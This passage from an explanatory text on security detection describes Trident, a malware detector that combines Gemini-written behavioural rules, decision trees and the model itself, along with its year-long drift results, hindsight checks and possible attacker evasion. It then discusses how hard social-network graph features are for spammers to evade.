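This left 8,648 rules. Many described the same behaviour in different words, so the researchers sorted them into 2,396 groups. The rules classify a new program as malicious if it matches more than six groups, benign if it matches none, and uncertain otherwise.

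These rules are explicit features, much like the ones an analyst would write, and anyone can read a rule and see what it looks for. The difference is that a language model wrote them and can produce thousands more much faster than an analyst could. They don't fit well into either the hand-engineered or the learned category, because the model used knowledge from its training to write fixed rules.

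Trident takes a majority vote among the rules, a set of decision trees and Gemini. The trees use static features, which are hand-engineered properties of a file that software can measure without running it. Gemini reads the sandbox report directly, but Trident uses it only when the rules and the trees disagree. On its own, Gemini flagged 8.8% of harmless programs in a test, far too many for practical use.

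### A year without retraining

Saul and colleagues built everything from programs dated up to September 2019 and tested it on programs from the following 12 months. The averages for the year were:

| Detector | F1 | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static features | 0.966 | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static features, retrained monthly | 0.978 | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Neurlux, a neural network that reads sandbox reports | 0.957 | 92.5% | 0.97% |
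| Behavioural rules alone | 0.964 | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding uncertain cases | 0.966 | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 0.982 | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Averaged over the year, the behavioural rules were no better than the static features, and on their own they raised 16 times as many false alarms, but they were more stable. The static detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 during the year, while Trident's began and ended at 0.975. For the first eight months, the rules were one or two percentage points behind the static detector even with Gemini's help, but they stayed fairly steady when the static detector's detection rate dropped.

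Saul and colleagues emphasised that the rules were better at catching new malware families, but their monthly figures suggest that changes within old families mattered more. In September 2020, the static detector missed 15% of malware from old families, which it had been trained on, while the rules with Gemini's help missed 3%. For new families, the figures were 27% and 17%, but these families made up only 15% of that month's malware. Overall, the static detector missed about 17% of the month's malware and the rules missed about 5%. Old families accounted for about 10 points of that gap of nearly 12 points.

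This fits the idea that malware authors often change how a malicious file is built but are slower to change what it does. They may change the file during routine updates without thinking about detectors. Retraining the static detector each month with labels for just 1% of the previous month's files also prevented the decline, giving it an average F1 close to Trident's.

### Is behaviour the reason?

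Neurlux and two simpler detectors used the same sandbox reports, and all three lost accuracy in the second half of the year. Measuring behaviour was therefore not enough to keep a detector accurate, and how the detector used the measurements also mattered.

Saul and colleagues suspected that the language model's general knowledge explained the difference. In an older collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of samples, all of them malicious. An ordinary classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware. A language model has learned that Spotify is a music service, so it is unlikely to write such a rule.

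Hindsight is another possible explanation. The malware dates from 2019 and 2020, but Gemini's training data runs to January 2025. That data may include reports about malware that appeared after September 2019, showing which kinds of behaviour remained common. An analyst writing rules in 2019 would not have had that information.

The researchers checked for this with malware that first appeared in 2026, after the model's training data ended. Rules based on 4,307 of these programs detected 93.9% of another 589, almost the same as the 94.2% in the main test. This is good evidence that the rules don't depend on the model memorising particular samples. But both groups came from 2026, so the check doesn't show whether rules written without hindsight would still work a year later. The researchers also had no new harmless programs, so they couldn't measure false alarms on software from 2026.

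### What an attacker who knew the rules could do

The malware writers in the main test could not have known the rules, because Gemini wrote the rules about six years after the malware was made. The test therefore measured concept drift, not adaptation by attackers. In the REPLICANT experiments, resistance to one did little to improve resistance to the other, so Trident's steady performance over the year is weak evidence of how it would perform if attackers studied it.

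If a public scanning service used Trident's rules, malware developers could adapt their programs to evade them. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers often submit early versions of their malware to such services, then change it until nothing is detected.

The more closely a rule describes something the attack needs, the harder it is to evade. An attacker can easily evade a rule that matches a particular file name by changing the name. Evading a rule that detects programs starting themselves again after a reboot may require finding another way to keep the malware running, or giving up that ability. Some of Gemini's rules were meant to match randomly generated names, but they also matched more ordinary names than intended.

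The threshold makes evasion somewhat harder. If a program matches ten groups of rules, its author would have to defeat four to make the result uncertain and all ten to make the rules classify the program as benign. This resembles spreading a detector's weight evenly over many features, which helped protect Drebin.

But an attacker may not have to change the harmful behaviour. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short sandbox reports. Some of these programs had crashed, and others may have recognised the sandbox and done nothing. Phishers do something similar when they show automated visitors a harmless page. The harmful behaviour is a conserved feature on the victim's computer but not in the sandbox, the only place the detector can monitor it.

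Trident's static detector is supposed to cover this gap, and the higher detection rate in the table suggests that it often does. But the voting system limits how much it can help. If a program does nothing suspicious in the sandbox, no rules will match, and Gemini will probably classify the report as harmless too. The program then passes by two votes to one, even if the static detector classifies it as malicious with high confidence.

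Running a program in a sandbox can also take five minutes or more, so a company would need to handle easy cases another way. But the rules are relatively easy to replace. When attackers defeat one, defenders could give the language model a few new samples and automatically test the rules it writes. They would still need to notice the new malware and obtain a report that shows what it does.

### Relations between accounts

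A spammer on a social network can write any profile and reword any message, but can't decide who accepts a friend request. Features based on an account's connections may therefore be harder for spammers to change than features based on its profile or messages.

The cost depends on who controls the other accounts. Yang and colleagues' clustering coefficient exposes a spammer whose bought followers have no links to each other. But suppose the spammer runs 20 fake accounts and has them all befriend one another. Each account has 19 neighbours with 171 links among them, which gives the highest possible coefficient:

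2 × 171 / (19 × 18) = 1

The spammer can create these links with a short program. Links to established accounts that the spammer doesn't control would be a better signal. If real users accept one friend request in ten, an account needs about 500 requests to gain 50 real friends. The 450 ignored or refused requests could also be a warning sign.

Attackers can avoid this effort by hijacking real accounts. A stolen account already has years of genuine friendships, so its connections look normal. The phishing attack that Facebook detected in its eighth hour had spread through such accounts. To catch a hijacked account, a detector would have to notice a change in the account's behaviour, such as a sudden burst of messages containing links.

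Whether the clustering coefficient is as hard to evade as Yang and colleagues predicted therefore depends on how many spammers switch to hijacked accounts or build networks of fake friends once a social network starts using the feature to detect them.
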